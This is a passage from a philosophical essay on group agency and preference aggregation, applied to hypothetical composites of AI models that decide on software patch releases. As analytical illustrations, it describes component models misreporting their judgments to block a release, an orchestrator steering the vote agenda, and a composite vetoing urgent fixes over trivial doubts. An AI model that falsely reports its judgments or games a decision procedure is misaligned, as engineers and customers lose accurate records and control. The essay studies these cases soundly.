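The law could also explain the pattern. Rich and Knowlton (2025), in *Courts as Multivocal Group Agents*, describe the "narrowest grounds" doctrine, under which US courts look among the judges who supported the outcome for points on which a majority of judges agree. In one of their examples, four judges hold that a law requires more funding for hospitals in large population areas, two hold that it requires more for all hospitals, and three hold that it requires neither. Six judges agree that hospitals in large population areas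 must get more funding, so that requirement becomes the precedent. Lower courts that follow this doctrine would favour majority-supported rulings whatever they thought about group minds. The study's individualist reading could still be right, since the doctrine gives priority to what most judges accept, but the citations would then reflect one legal system's rule rather than a general view of groups.

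It is also not clear that List and Pettit should expect equal weight. A court that publishes conflicting majorities has not used any of the procedures they recommend for keeping a group rational. Legal scholars complain that such decisions create confusing precedents, and after *Tidewater* some courts followed the votes on the reasons while others followed the outcome. These complaints fit List and Pettit's idea that people think something is wrong when a group agent contradicts itself. The study is stronger evidence against the idea that observers will supply a coherent set of reasons for a group that has not produced one.

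Other courts treat split decisions differently. Rich and Knowlton report that in Canada a judge who dissents from the outcome can still help form a majority on a legal issue. In *R. v. Tutton*, the judges of Canada's Supreme Court split evenly on the result, yet lawyers still cite the case for its discussion of the mental element of crimes. Rich and Knowlton argue that such courts can keep both sets of votes because the vote on the outcome settles the dispute between the parties, while the votes on the issues guide later cases. They contrast this with a city council deciding whether to close a road to cars, which cannot act on both the majority's view of the reasons and the majority's vote on the closure when the two conflict.

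A composite that controls software releases is usually more like the council. Its engineers could keep both sets of votes, using the vote on deployment for the current patch and the votes on P and Q to choose tests for later patches. But the contradiction would return as soon as the component that drafts customer notices relied on the recorded votes on P and Q.

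## Whether group agents are real or a convenient fiction

When lawyers report what the Supreme Court thinks, they may be describing a real agent or using shorthand for what nine judges did. List holds that some groups are real agents. Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, argues that only the members are agents and that the group agent is at most a useful fiction. Both accept that a group can act on judgments most of its members reject, but they disagree about whether explaining this requires a group agent.

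### The indispensability argument

List's case for realism has two premises:

1. Nobody can make sense of how certain organised groups behave without ascribing agency to them.
2. If explaining an entity's behaviour requires ascribing a property to it, that is a provisional reason to believe the entity has the property.

Together they give a provisional reason to believe that these groups are agents.

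Premise 1 is mainly a claim about the social sciences. Economists treat firms as rational agents that maximise expected profit, and some theorists of international relations model the Cold War as a game between two players, the United States and the Soviet Union. List suggests that a profit-maximising firm fits the textbook picture of a self-interested rational agent better than any human being. List (2023), in *Do group agents have free will?*, adds that there is no neat scheme for translating these theories' claims about firms and states into claims about individuals.

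Premise 2 comes from the philosophy of science. Nobody observes an electromagnetic field directly, but physicists believe in such fields because their best explanations need them. This reason for belief is provisional because scientists may revise a theory or find special grounds for distrusting it.

Some philosophers reject premise 2, because a theory can be useful without being true. Moen points out that theorists who model states as agents usually don't believe that states are agents. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, compares talk of group agents to the laws of thermodynamics, which are simpler than a description of every particle but can be reduced to such a description. The comparison doesn't clearly support Spiegel's view, because physicists can explain a gas's temperature by the motion of its molecules and still regard temperature as real.

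Group agents might likewise be both real and reducible. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, explains that List and Pettit call this position "redundant realism" because everything it says about groups could be put in terms of individuals. List and Pettit want a stronger conclusion, so they need premise 1.

### Causes that survive changes among the members

A group acts only through its members, so its own intentions may seem to cause nothing. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim raised the same problem about minds, arguing that if brain states cause all of our behavior, mental states cause none of it. In their book, List and Pettit answered that a group's intention "programs" for an action while individuals implement it. List now prefers to identify causes by what makes a difference to the outcome.

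On this account, a group's intention causes its action if the action would not have happened without the intention and, given the intention, would still have happened in slightly different circumstances. The exact pattern of members' attitudes often fails the first condition, because a different pattern would have led to the same action. In a large vote, for example, the result rarely changes if one member votes differently. And if a group votes on each reason, as in the employees' decision about their pay rise, it may do something that no member wants, so no member's intention to do it can be the cause.

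List and Spiekermann (2013) make a similar point in *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science* about social regularities that persist when the individuals behind them change. They use it to help reconcile explanations of politics based on individuals with those that give institutions a causal role of their own.

Under premise-based voting, the three models deploy the patch in 16 of their 64 possible profiles. But in 15 of those 16, at least one premise passes by two votes to one, so a single changed answer could stop the release. List accepts that the members' attitudes may also be causes in such close cases, but denies that this prevents the group's intention from being a cause.

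Individualists can also reply, for groups of any size, that explaining a decision through the members does not require listing their exact votes. "At least two models accept P and at least two accept Q" mentions only the models, and it is true in exactly the 16 profiles that lead to deployment. Robustness is therefore a reason to prefer explanations that leave out detail, but these need not mention a group agent. Such a description is easy to write for three models and a short rule, but perhaps nobody could write one for a company whose decisions pass through dozens of committees. List's argument is strongest for groups like that.

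### How members can control the outcome

Moen relies on a principle from Dennett, which List and Pettit also accept, that we should ascribe no more intelligence or rationality to a system than we need to understand its behaviour. If the members' own aims explain what a group does, we don't need to posit a group mind.

One way to control a group is to set its agenda. Suppose model B, which accepts P but opposes deployment, chooses what the three models vote on. If it puts only deployment to the vote, the composite holds the patch back. If it puts P and Q to the vote instead, the composite deploys the patch and records that P is true. List and Pettit would see this as a procedure that keeps the group's judgments consistent, while Moen would see it as a way for B to get whichever result it cares about more.

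Members who do not control the agenda can still misreport their judgments, and formal results on manipulation show that few procedures prevent this. Suppose the composite uses premise-based voting and B's top priority is stopping the patch.

| | P, honest answers | P, reported answers | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | yes | yes | yes |
| Model B | yes | no | no |
| Model C | no | no | yes |
| Majority | yes | no | yes |

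If everyone is honest, the composite deploys the patch, so B falsely denies P to block it. B's aim, the other votes and the voting rule fully explain the decision.

Moen goes further and argues that the members' priorities, not the procedure, determine the result. If B and C care most about the decision, they can block the patch under premise-based voting by each denying the premise they accept. If B cares most about getting P accepted and C about Q, they can vote honestly under premise-based voting. Under conclusion-based voting, they would both vote to deploy, against their own judgment, because a decision to deploy commits the composite to P and Q.

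| | B and C care most about their premise | B and C care most about the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Premise-based voting | deploy | hold back |
| Conclusion-based voting | deploy | hold back |

The table depends on B and C acting on their priorities whenever they can. But people also answer honestly because they think lying is wrong, or because they have not thought about where their answers will lead. Moen allows that someone who controls the agenda may decline on principle to exploit it, and replies that the choice still affects the outcome. That is true, but a person can affect an outcome without aiming at it. If B votes honestly and dislikes the result, an explanation of the result has to include the procedure as well as B's preferences.

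Sincere voting also matters to the realists' argument. *Eliminating Group Agency* (Moen, 2021) argues that the contradictions a group mind is supposed to resolve arise only if members vote sincerely. List and Pettit suggest two ways to make members prefer sincerity, but Moen expects neither to work.

Misreporting can also give a group beliefs that none of its members holds. Suppose all three models know that the patch fixes the flaw, but B and C think it breaks something else and want to block it. Neither knows how the others will vote, so both deny P as a precaution, although Q would have failed anyway. The composite then records, by two votes to one, that the flaw remains open. List and Pettit describe members as a group's "eyes and ears", and Moen replies that members may have reasons to hide what they see. We can understand why the composite missed an obvious truth only by looking at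 B and C, not by treating the composite as an agent.

Moen's objection is weaker if such cases are rare. A robot with a faulty sensor also forms false beliefs that make sense only to someone who looks inside it, but it is still an agent if it usually gets things right. The objection is therefore strongest against groups whose members often mislead one another.

### Three kinds of fiction

Moen would let people keep talking about what groups believe and want. Following Pettit, Moen distinguishes three ways such talk can be useful without being literally true.

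An expressive fiction is a figure of speech. "The company denied the report" is shorthand for what some people at the company said. A pragmatic fiction gives authority to whoever speaks for the group. Thomas Hobbes thought that a group has no voice until a person or an assembly speaks for it, and that in an assembly the majority's voice counts as everyone's. A theoretical fiction helps researchers explain and predict what groups do, as when they say a country "wants" to cut its defence budget but "believes" its rival will not do the same.

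All three kinds of fiction could apply to the patch composite. A developer who writes "the system rejected the patch" uses an expressive fiction. A company that treats the composite's output as its official release decision uses a pragmatic one. An engineer who predicts the composite's decisions by supposing it wants to avoid outages uses a theoretical one.

Spiegel interprets penalties on companies in a similar way. A US regulator fined Facebook about five billion dollars for privacy violations. In Spiegel's view, regulators may penalise a whole company because they cannot identify every responsible individual, and the cost may fall on employees or investors who knew nothing about the violations. The practice may be necessary, but for Spiegel it does not show that Facebook is an agent in addition to the people in it.

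Pettit accepts that talk of what the bond market wants is only a metaphor, but rejects all three kinds of fiction as accounts of well-organised groups. He challenges the theoretical kind by asking what is fictional about a group's agency if treating the group as an agent reliably predicts what it does. Dennett would say that nothing about it is fictional. Moen replies that such predictions do not show a group to be an agent if its members control what it believes and does.

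### How the realists reply

List grants that some questions require looking at a group's members, but denies that all do. Someone studying a lawsuit between a person and a corporation can treat the corporation as a single agent with a set of options, while someone studying the corporation's internal politics has to look at its members and may temporarily stop treating it as an agent. On this view, Moen's examples of strategic voting show only that explanations in terms of individuals are better for some purposes.

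The strength of the argument then depends largely on what "indispensable" means. List writes that ascribing agency to some groups seems "at least practically indispensable", which is compatible with a long and complicated explanation that mentions only individuals. Spiegel thinks such an explanation always exists, at least in principle. If premise 2 requires only practical indispensability, List has a good case for large organisations. But if it requires that no other explanation could exist even in principle, the case is much weaker, and the comparison with electromagnetic fields is less apt.

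One can also look inside a group and still attribute attitudes to it. Corver (2025), in *Explaining collective agency*, argues that the attitudes of the members involved in a group's internal processes should be the main evidence for what the group believes and wants. On that approach, discovering that B and C lied about P would be a reason to doubt that the composite believes what it recorded, but it would not show that the composite has no beliefs at all.

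Realists also defend their view by comparing a group's members to a person's neurons. Moen objects that neurons do not have aims or vote strategically. List and Pettit concede that people describe both groups and their members, but not neurons, as having beliefs and desires. They still think the two cases are fundamentally similar. Spiegel, who quotes this concession, replies that they assume the similarity without proving it.

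### Who chooses the procedure

Townsend raises a different difficulty, about how a group agent could come into existence. According to List and Pettit, people turn themselves into a group agent by adopting procedures that keep their collective judgments rational. But choosing a procedure looks like a group decision. If the group can already make such decisions rationally, it is an agent before it adopts the procedure, and if it cannot, it is unclear who makes the choice. There is also a risk of regress, because a group that wants to settle questions in a fixed order must first agree on the order, which may require another procedure.

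Pettit answers that individuals can do this work before any group agent exists. They can form a joint intention, in which each person intends that they achieve something together and intends to do their part because they believe the others intend the same, and all of them know this. Every intention belongs to an individual. Each person then has a reason to avoid contradictory group judgments, because these would get in the way of their shared purpose. They can act together to set goals and adopt procedures.

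Townsend agrees that a shared purpose can explain why contradictions matter. Suppose a television station asks three viewers whether Olympic diving should replace one of two programmes. A majority says yes, but one majority opposes dropping the first programme and another opposes dropping the second. This contradiction is a problem for the station but not for the viewers, unless they buy the station and have to run it.

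Townsend doubts that joint action can complete the process of forming a group agent. Members who reason on behalf of a group act partly as its machinery, and Townsend does not think people can jointly intend to become such machinery. Townsend tentatively suggests that a group's status as an agent depends partly on outsiders treating it as one.

This doubt seems too strong. Two companies that agree to arbitration intend to be bound by a ruling that either may dislike. The founders of a club can likewise agree unanimously to accept the results of later votes. Such an agreement can also stop the regress, because unanimity on one question does not require a group that is already rational across many.

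Most composites avoid the circularity because engineers write the orchestration before the components start work. The composite may then have no purpose of its own and, like the viewers' answers, only serve someone else's. However, List's conditions for agency do not require an agent to choose its own goals, and the robot that sets objects upright did not choose its goal either. The circularity could return if several models had to agree on their own rules, but a default rule or an orchestrator with the final say would prevent it.

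### When the members are AI models

Moen's examples and List's replies concern people, so applying them to AI components is an extrapolation. Moen's explanation works only if a component has an aim beyond answering correctly and has information about how its answer affects the decision. It may also have to predict the other votes. A model whose only aim is to stop the patch can deny both premises every time, but one that also aims to keep records accurate must predict the votes, since it would lie only if the lie were likely to change the decision.

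Many components do not meet these conditions. If B receives some code and has to report only whether it closes a security hole, its input may not indicate that the answer will be used to decide on a release. B might make a mistake, but it has no outcome to steer towards. In this role B is more like a neuron or a sense organ than a voter, even if the same model would act as an agent elsewhere. Moen's objection to the comparison with neurons therefore has much less force here. List admits that individuals and groups are less clearly separate levels than brain and mind, because there are agents at both the individual and the group level. The separation is clearer for a composite made of narrow components, since an engineer might ascribe goals to the whole but not to the parts.

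This removes an objection to realism but does not establish premise 1. Anyone with the logs and the voting rule can explain what three narrow components did without ascribing goals to the composite or the models. Engineers do choose the questions, but usually before they see a particular patch, so they can make the composite more cautious in general but cannot steer each decision as Moen's agenda-setter does.

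Other components are closer to Moen's voters. B's instructions might make it responsible for preventing outages and describe how the votes determine the release, or its training might have rewarded it for releases that caused no trouble. It could then infer that denying P would stop the patch. If B denied P for that reason, Moen's explanation would be correct, and an engineer investigating why the composite had recorded a falsehood should examine B.

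Copies of one model may be good at predicting one another's votes, since each can use its own answer as a guide. They would have little reason to mislead one another if they had the same instructions, but conflicting roles might give them both the motive and the foresight that Moen's argument requires.

An orchestrator has the most control, because it can read the workers' reports before choosing the next question. Suppose A is the orchestrator, its goal is to release the patch, and the reports show that a direct vote on deployment would fail. It can put P and Q to a vote instead. A's goal would then explain the decision, and calling it the composite's goal would be a pragmatic fiction of the kind Hobbes described.

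Realists have a better chance with large composites, where nobody can follow every exchange. In the Fermat experiment, engineers could probably have replaced one helper with another copy and still expected the team to pursue the proof. But people had given the agents that goal, so this robustness is easy to explain without supposing that the team had a goal of its own. Supporting Premise 1 would require a pattern of behaviour that persists when components change and that the components' instructions and individual aims do not explain. List can draw on established theories of firms and states, but there are few comparable theories of composites.

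## From group judgments to group goals

An agent needs goals as well as beliefs, but the discursive dilemma concerns only beliefs. A composite could form coherent judgments about every patch without favouring any outcome over another. One way to extend the theory to goals is to reinterpret what it means to accept a proposition. List points out that accepting a proposition usually means believing it, but could also mean desiring it to be true. The theorems then apply to desires, provided that desires must be complete and consistent.

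That proviso is hard to defend for desires taken one at a time. An engineer can want to release a patch today and also want no risk of an outage, while knowing that both can't happen. To act, the engineer has to rank the available options, and most of the theory of group goals is about rankings.

### Rankings as judgments

One can write a ranking as a set of yes-or-no judgments of the form "x is better than y". Dietrich and List build the usual requirements on rankings into the logic of these judgments. If x is better than y, then y is not better than x. If x is better than y and y is better than z, then x is better than z. One of any two options must be better than the other, which rules out ties. A set of judgments that breaks these requirements is inconsistent, just as accepting P and Q but rejecting deployment is inconsistent under the company's policy.

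Suppose the company adds a third option, a trial release of the patch to a few customers. Model A ranks the options in the order release now, trial, hold back. Model B's order is trial, hold back, release now, and Model C's is hold back, release now, trial.

| | Release is better than trial | Trial is better than hold | Release is better than hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | yes | yes | yes |
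| Model B | no | yes | no |
| Model C | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority ranks release above trial, trial above hold, and hold above release. This is Condorcet's paradox, known since the 18th century. As in the discursive dilemma, each model is consistent but the majority is not. Three options can be ranked in six ways, so three models have 6³ = 216 possible combinations of rankings. A cycle occurs in 12 of them, or about 5.6%.

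A cyclic ranking cannot serve as a goal because, whichever option the composite chooses, it ranks another available option higher. If it compares the options two at a time and keeps the winner, the option that enters last always wins. Comparing release with trial first leaves release, which then loses to hold. Comparing trial with hold first leaves trial, which then loses to release. The order of the comparisons therefore determines the outcome. A composite that would pay a small fee to exchange any option for one it ranks higher could pay three times and end up with the option it started with.

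The cycle matters only when all three options are available. If a trial is impossible, the majority prefers holding the patch back to releasing it, and the composite can act on that preference.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this problem extends beyond majority voting. With three or more options, no rule meets all four of the following conditions, which List and Pettit set out. The rule must produce a group ranking for every combination of individual rankings. If every member ranks x above y, the group must do so too. The group's ranking of x and y must depend only on how members rank those two options. No member may be a dictator, whose strict preferences always become the group's.

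Dietrich and List derive the theorem, for rankings without ties, from their theorem about judgments. Arrow's condition on pairs of options becomes independence, and his unanimity condition becomes the requirement that the group accept what all its members accept. It remains to show that the agenda is connected densely enough for a dictatorship to follow, which requires a chain of inferences from any judgment to any other. This chain leads from a judgment to its opposite:

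1. Release is better than trial. If trial is better than hold, then release is better than hold.
2. Release is better than hold. If trial is better than release, then trial is better than hold.
3. Trial is better than hold. If hold is better than release, then trial is better than release.

Each step needs only its own assumption. The original patch agenda has no such chain, which is why a rule that gave every model a veto could keep the group's judgments consistent. The veto rule fails for rankings. Under it, the group accepts each of the three propositions in the table above only if all the models do. Suppose A ranks the options trial, release, hold; B ranks them release, hold, trial; and C ranks them release, trial, hold. All three rank release above hold, but A denies that release is better than trial, and B denies that trial is better than hold. The group therefore rejects those two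 propositions, and ends up ranking release above hold, hold above trial, and trial above release. Majority voting would have produced a coherent group ranking from the same three orders.

In their work on unbiased rules, Dietrich and List explain that Arrow's theorem applies whenever there are enough options for majority voting to produce a cycle, but many judgment agendas allow the discursive dilemma without leading to an impossibility like Arrow's. An engineer who wants coherent group rankings therefore has fewer rules to choose from than one who wants coherent judgments on a patch.

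One objection is that believing x to be better is not the same as wanting x. Dietrich and List reply that one can read the propositions as claims about what the group prefers, and a member's judgment set as the claims that the member desires to be true. The mathematics stays the same. The objection still matters in practice for a composite, because a ranking that is only stored in a log does not affect what the composite does. The ranking can be part of a goal only if the orchestration uses it to choose actions.

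Translating judgments into preferences is harder. List and Pettit consider treating each whole judgment set as an option, which would give the patch agenda four options. But a model's judgments would then show only which option it ranks first, and Arrow's theorem requires a full ranking from every member.

### Strength of preference

Rankings leave out how much better one option is than another. Economists often represent this with utilities, numbers that measure how good each outcome is for someone. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

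The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a group can combine such preferences in essentially one way. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, states the theorem for choices between lotteries with known odds. Suppose that the members and the group all rank lotteries by expected utility, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant:

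U(group) = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ + constant.

In the three-way example, the models might have these utilities:

| | Release | Trial | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Model C | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

The cycle disappears and the trial wins. This does not contradict Arrow's theorem, because the group's choice between release and trial now depends on how strongly each model prefers one to the other, and Arrow's condition on pairs excludes that information.

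Harsanyi's theorem does not fix the weights, which can even be zero or negative. To rule this out, we must also require the group to prefer an option whenever at least one member prefers it and none opposes it. If C's weight is three times the others', holding the patch back scores highest, at 3.4, against 1.9 for release and 1.8 for the trial. C's choices don't reveal the right weight, because tripling all of C's utilities leaves its preferences unchanged, so an engineer has to decide how much each model counts.

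The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to an AI that acts for many people. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal to build an AI that does what humanity would want on reflection. The post argues that an AI that does not maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities may choose something worse for everyone.

### Members who also disagree about the facts

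Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Suppose A and B disagree about both the facts and what is good. A wants the company to release patches faster, and B wants it to slow down. Action a is a trial release that will settle the policy. If the trial succeeds (event E), the company will speed up, which is worth +1 to A and −1 to B. If it fails, the company will slow down, which is worth −1 to A and +1 to B. Action b keeps the current policy with a small improvement, worth 0.1 to each for certain. A thinks the trial will probably succeed, and B thinks it will probably fail.

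| | Probability of E | Utility of a if E | Utility of a if not E | Expected utility of a | Utility of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | +1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Model B | 0.1 | −1 | +1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

A's expected utility from the trial is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. B's is also 0.8, because its probabilities and utilities are both the reverse of A's, so both prefer a to b. A composite that averages their beliefs and their utilities assigns 0 to a and prefers b. This would hold for any group probability for E, because the average utility of a is 0 whether or not the trial succeeds.

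Neither model shares this group preference, and nobody could infer it from their preferences between a and b. If both models gained 1 from a success, lost 1 from a failure and gave success a probability of 0.9, each would again value a at 0.8 and b at 0.1, but the composite would choose a. Premise-based voting produces the same kind of irreducibility in judgments, but here the irreducibility affects what the composite prefers.

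Unequal weights can restore agreement, but only if they heavily favour one model. If A has weight w in both averages, the group's value for a is 0.8(2w − 1)². This exceeds 0.1, the value of b, only if one model has more than about 68% of the weight. If b were worth 0.79 to each model, both would still prefer a, but the group would agree only if one model had more than about 99.7%. As the value of b approaches 0.8, the required weight approaches 100%.

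General theorems lead to the same conclusion. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, consider groups that form their beliefs from members' beliefs alone and their values from members' values alone. If such a group adopts every belief that all its members share, and never chooses an option when every member prefers another, then one member must dictate the group's beliefs.

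Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian aggregation*, reached a similar result without assuming that the group combines beliefs and values separately. Suppose that the group and its members all maximise expected utility, and that the members' probabilities and utilities differ enough. If the group has to follow every unanimous strict preference, either its probabilities or its utilities must be those of a single member. If it also has to be indifferent whenever all members are, and to prefer any option that some members prefer and none opposes, no group probabilities and utilities can meet all the conditions.

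### Agreement for conflicting reasons

These theorems are a problem only if a group ought to follow its members' unanimous preferences. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that it need not when members agree for conflicting reasons. In Mongin's example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to a rich neighbour. Some want the old way of life to end and expect the bridge to end it, while others want to keep that way of life and expect the bridge to add only a little convenience. Mongin thinks their agreement gives an outside funder no reason to build the bridge.

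The models' agreement on the trial is spurious in the same way, so it is not obviously a mistake for a composite to reject the trial. But Mongin does not think spurious agreement counts in favour of the other option either, so the composite's choice of b still needs a justification, such as a reason for averaging the two models' utilities.

In 2004, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler restored a version of Harsanyi's result by requiring the group to follow its members' agreement only on choices whose outcomes depend on events to which all members give the same probability. The group must then average its members' utilities and their beliefs. This condition doesn't require the group to follow the models' agreement on the trial, because the models give E different probabilities.

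Averaging people's probabilities can mislead even when they agree. Mongin imagines an urn in which a few of the balls, say 10%, are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Someone who draws a white ball thinks there is a 10% chance that the total number of white balls drawn is even, since that would require the other person to have drawn white too. If both report 10%, the average is also 10%. But anyone who hears both reports can work out that both people drew white, so the number is certainly even.

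*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) calls this problem "complementary ignorance". It could easily affect a composite whose workers see different evidence. An orchestrator that averages their probabilities may be confidently wrong when it could have found the answer by asking each worker what it saw.

### Incomplete preferences and shifting weights

A group can follow every unanimous preference if it is allowed to leave some options unranked. The simplest such rule ranks x above y only when every member does. It puts a above b in the trial case and never produces a cycle. But in the earlier three-way example, the models disagree about every pair, so the group has no preferences and needs another way to choose. Under this rule, a group has only the preferences that all its members share, so the rule cannot give a composite an irreducible goal.

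Members' own preferences can be incomplete too. Dietrich cites a result that groups can respect unanimity when imprecise beliefs make their members' preferences incomplete. Suppose A accepts any probability for E from 0.5 to 0.9, and B accepts any from 0.1 to 0.5. The trial is then worth somewhere between 0 and 0.8 to each model, so neither can rank it against a guaranteed 0.1, and the spurious agreement disappears.

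Another response is to let the weights shift from case to case. With 70% of the weight on A, the group values the trial at about 0.13 and prefers it to b. But if b were worth 0.2, the weights would have to shift again for the group to agree with its members. A composite that changed its weights for each decision would not pursue any stable combination of its components' aims. Dietrich's theory allows the weights to change when members' values change, but not when members only learn something new.

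### Logarithmic pooling

A group can also combine beliefs by multiplying probabilities instead of averaging them. Logarithmic pooling, which Dietrich calls geometric, raises each member's probability for a possibility to the power of that member's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales them so they sum to 1 over all possibilities. With two equally weighted members, this means taking the square root of the product before rescaling. In the trial case, √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3 for both success and failure. Rescaling makes each probability 0.5, and the composite still rejects the trial.

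The advantage of logarithmic pooling appears when new evidence arrives. Dietrich adapts an example from Gilboa and colleagues, in which two men want to fight a duel because each expects to win. They then learn that the second man does not have the better weapon.

| | Man 1 is stronger | Man 2 is stronger | Man 2 has the better weapon | After the news: man 1 is stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man 1 | 85% | 5% | 10% | 94.4% |
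| Man 2 | 15% | 15% | 70% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 10% | 40% | 72.2% |
| Logarithmic pool | 50.4% | 12.2% | 37.4% | 80.5% |

A group that averaged the men's initial beliefs and then updated the result by the rules of probability would arrive at 50/60, or 83.3%. Averaging their beliefs after each man has updated gives 72.2%. With the utilities in Dietrich's example, the group would fight at 83.3% and decline at 72.2%. Logarithmic pooling gives 80.5% whether the pooling comes before or after the updating.

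Dietrich proves that a group must combine utilities by a weighted sum and beliefs by logarithmic pooling if there are three or more possible states of the world and the group meets four conditions. It must maximise expected utility, update correctly on shared evidence, respond smoothly to changes in its members' attitudes, and respect shared indifference at least when members agree on every probability. Averaging beliefs has the advantage that dividing a possibility into finer ones does not change the group's beliefs if the members' probabilities stay the same. But a composite that works on a task for days and keeps receiving evidence has good reason to pool logarithmically, since otherwise its plans may depend on whether it pools before or after the evidence comes in.

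Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, use logarithmic pooling to study how component agents could form a larger agent. They represent each agent by the probabilities it assigns to outcomes, and define its utility for an outcome as the logarithm of that outcome's probability. The larger agent's probabilities are the logarithmic pool of its components' probabilities. A component benefits from joining if its expected utility is higher under the larger agent's probabilities than under its own.

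Suppose models A and B both give the trial 80%, but A gives release 19% and hold 1%, while B gives release 1% and hold 19%. The pool gives the trial about 90%, and release and hold about 5% each. Each model's expected utility rises from −0.54 to −0.51, because pooling favours the option that both rank highest. Simple averaging would lower it to −0.81.

Lee and colleagues prove that every member can gain in this way only when there are three or more outcomes, and never under simple averaging. If two agents assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to one of two outcomes, their equal-weight pool is 0.5, and each agent's expected utility falls from −0.33 to −1.20. Even with more outcomes, some sets of agents cannot all benefit, whatever their weights.

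This does not solve the problem of combining beliefs with values. Lee and colleagues use the same probabilities to represent what an agent expects and what it favours, so their framework cannot describe a model that wants a trial to succeed but expects it to fail. A composite can also have a goal without benefiting all its components. Engineers can connect components that would each do better alone, and the pool will still favour some outcomes over others.

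### What counts as a composite's goal

Jørgensen and colleagues define a system as an agent with a given utility function if its behaviour is a rational response to that function in every context, usually by choosing whatever maximises the function's expected value. Any system would meet this definition, because any behaviour maximises a function that gives all outcomes the same value. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two contexts.

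Real composites make mistakes, so a practical definition has to be looser. A composite has an outcome as its goal if it tends to bring that outcome about across a range of circumstances, changing its actions when the circumstances require it. The goal can also be a ranking of outcomes, in which case the composite tends to bring about the highest-ranked one available. On List's view, something inside the composite must also play the role of a goal, as a voting rule might if it controls releases.

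The range of circumstances matters because several goals can explain a single choice. A composite that picks b over the trial might be maximising the models' average utility or avoiding risk. If b lowered each model's utility by 0.05 instead of raising it by 0.1, a composite that maximised the average would switch to the trial, while one that avoided all risk would still pick b.

By this definition, a goal written in a prompt is not necessarily the composite's goal. Suppose every component is prompted to keep customers secure, but the orchestration lets any one of them veto a release. If the composite holds back urgent security fixes over trivial doubts, even when delay is clearly more dangerous, it is not pursuing security.

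The designer's goal can also differ. The company may have built the composite to reduce support calls, but if no component receives information about calls, the composite cannot adjust its behaviour to reduce them. In the Fermat experiment, by contrast, the designers' goal, the written instructions and what the team pursued all seem to have been the same.

The composite's behaviour may also have regular effects that are not goals. For example, frequent vetoes would produce a growing backlog of unreleased patches. The backlog would be a side effect if the composite carried on as before after engineers cleared it. But if the composite found new ways to delay patches whenever the backlog shrank, that would be a reason to think delay was its goal.

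An irreducible goal can be deliberate. An engineer who programs a composite to average its models' beliefs and utilities may intend it to reject gambles like the trial, even though both models would take them.

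## Tests for whether a composite is an agent

In 2014 Pettit proposed a practical test for group agency, which is to treat the group as something that makes commitments and see whether it answers for them. Jørgensen and colleagues have since developed a formal test that requires no conversation with the group. It compares how the group responds to changes in its situation with how a single goal-directed decision-maker would respond. A composite could pass one of these tests and fail the other.

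### Answering for commitments

In the earlier case, the patch composite's customer notice describes the patch as effective and harmless, but its release component withholds the patch. Suppose a customer who knows the company's policy asks where the patch is. To answer for its notice, the composite would have to ship the patch, correct the notice or explain why the policy does not apply. If it apologises but keeps issuing the same notice and withholding the patch, it is a pretender by Pettit's standard.

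Pettit, in *Minds that speak form commitments and community*, explains why a commitment is more credible than a report. People who report their own beliefs as they would report someone else's can later say that the evidence about what they believed was misleading, or that their beliefs have changed since. With these excuses available, making a report carries little risk for the speaker. Someone who simply states that the patch is safe, which Pettit calls avowing the belief, can no longer say that they misread their own mind. A composite can also report or avow. "Two of three models judged the patch safe" is a report, and it stays true even if the patch turns out to be unsafe. If the composite instead says "The patch is safe", customers have grounds for complaint if it isn't.

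Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can make commitments. According to *AI assertion*, an entity can assert something only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the agents it deals with can sanction it. A composite that keeps no record of complaints would seem to fail the second requirement, because complaints don't affect what it does next. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that treating a chatbot as someone else's proxy leaves nobody properly responsible for what its words commit it to, and that the responsibility seems to belong to the chatbot itself. So either chatbots do not really speak, or we need a broader notion of responsibility.

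It can also be hard to tell whether the composite itself has answered. If engineers read the complaint and correct the notice by hand, the company has answered instead. If one customer-service model does all the apologising and correcting, perhaps only that model has passed. The test is also biased towards systems that talk. List and Pettit's robot, which silently sets objects upright, would fail it despite meeting all three of their conditions for agency. Pettit's criterion is good at identifying groups that make public statements but only appear to be agents. It is less useful for composites that only act.

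### Policies that respond to the world

For silent systems, the evidence has to come from behaviour. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. In one example, a mouse in the middle of three squares can go left or right, but ice makes it slip the opposite way 25% of the time. The cheese has a 90% chance of being on the right. The mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%, if it goes right, and 30% if it goes left. If the mouse slipped 75% of the time, the two probabilities would swap, and a mouse that had learned about the ice would go left.

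A rock that happens to block a pipe would stay the same if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. A thermostat doesn't adapt either. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on in the cold. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way, because the trained policy is frozen but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

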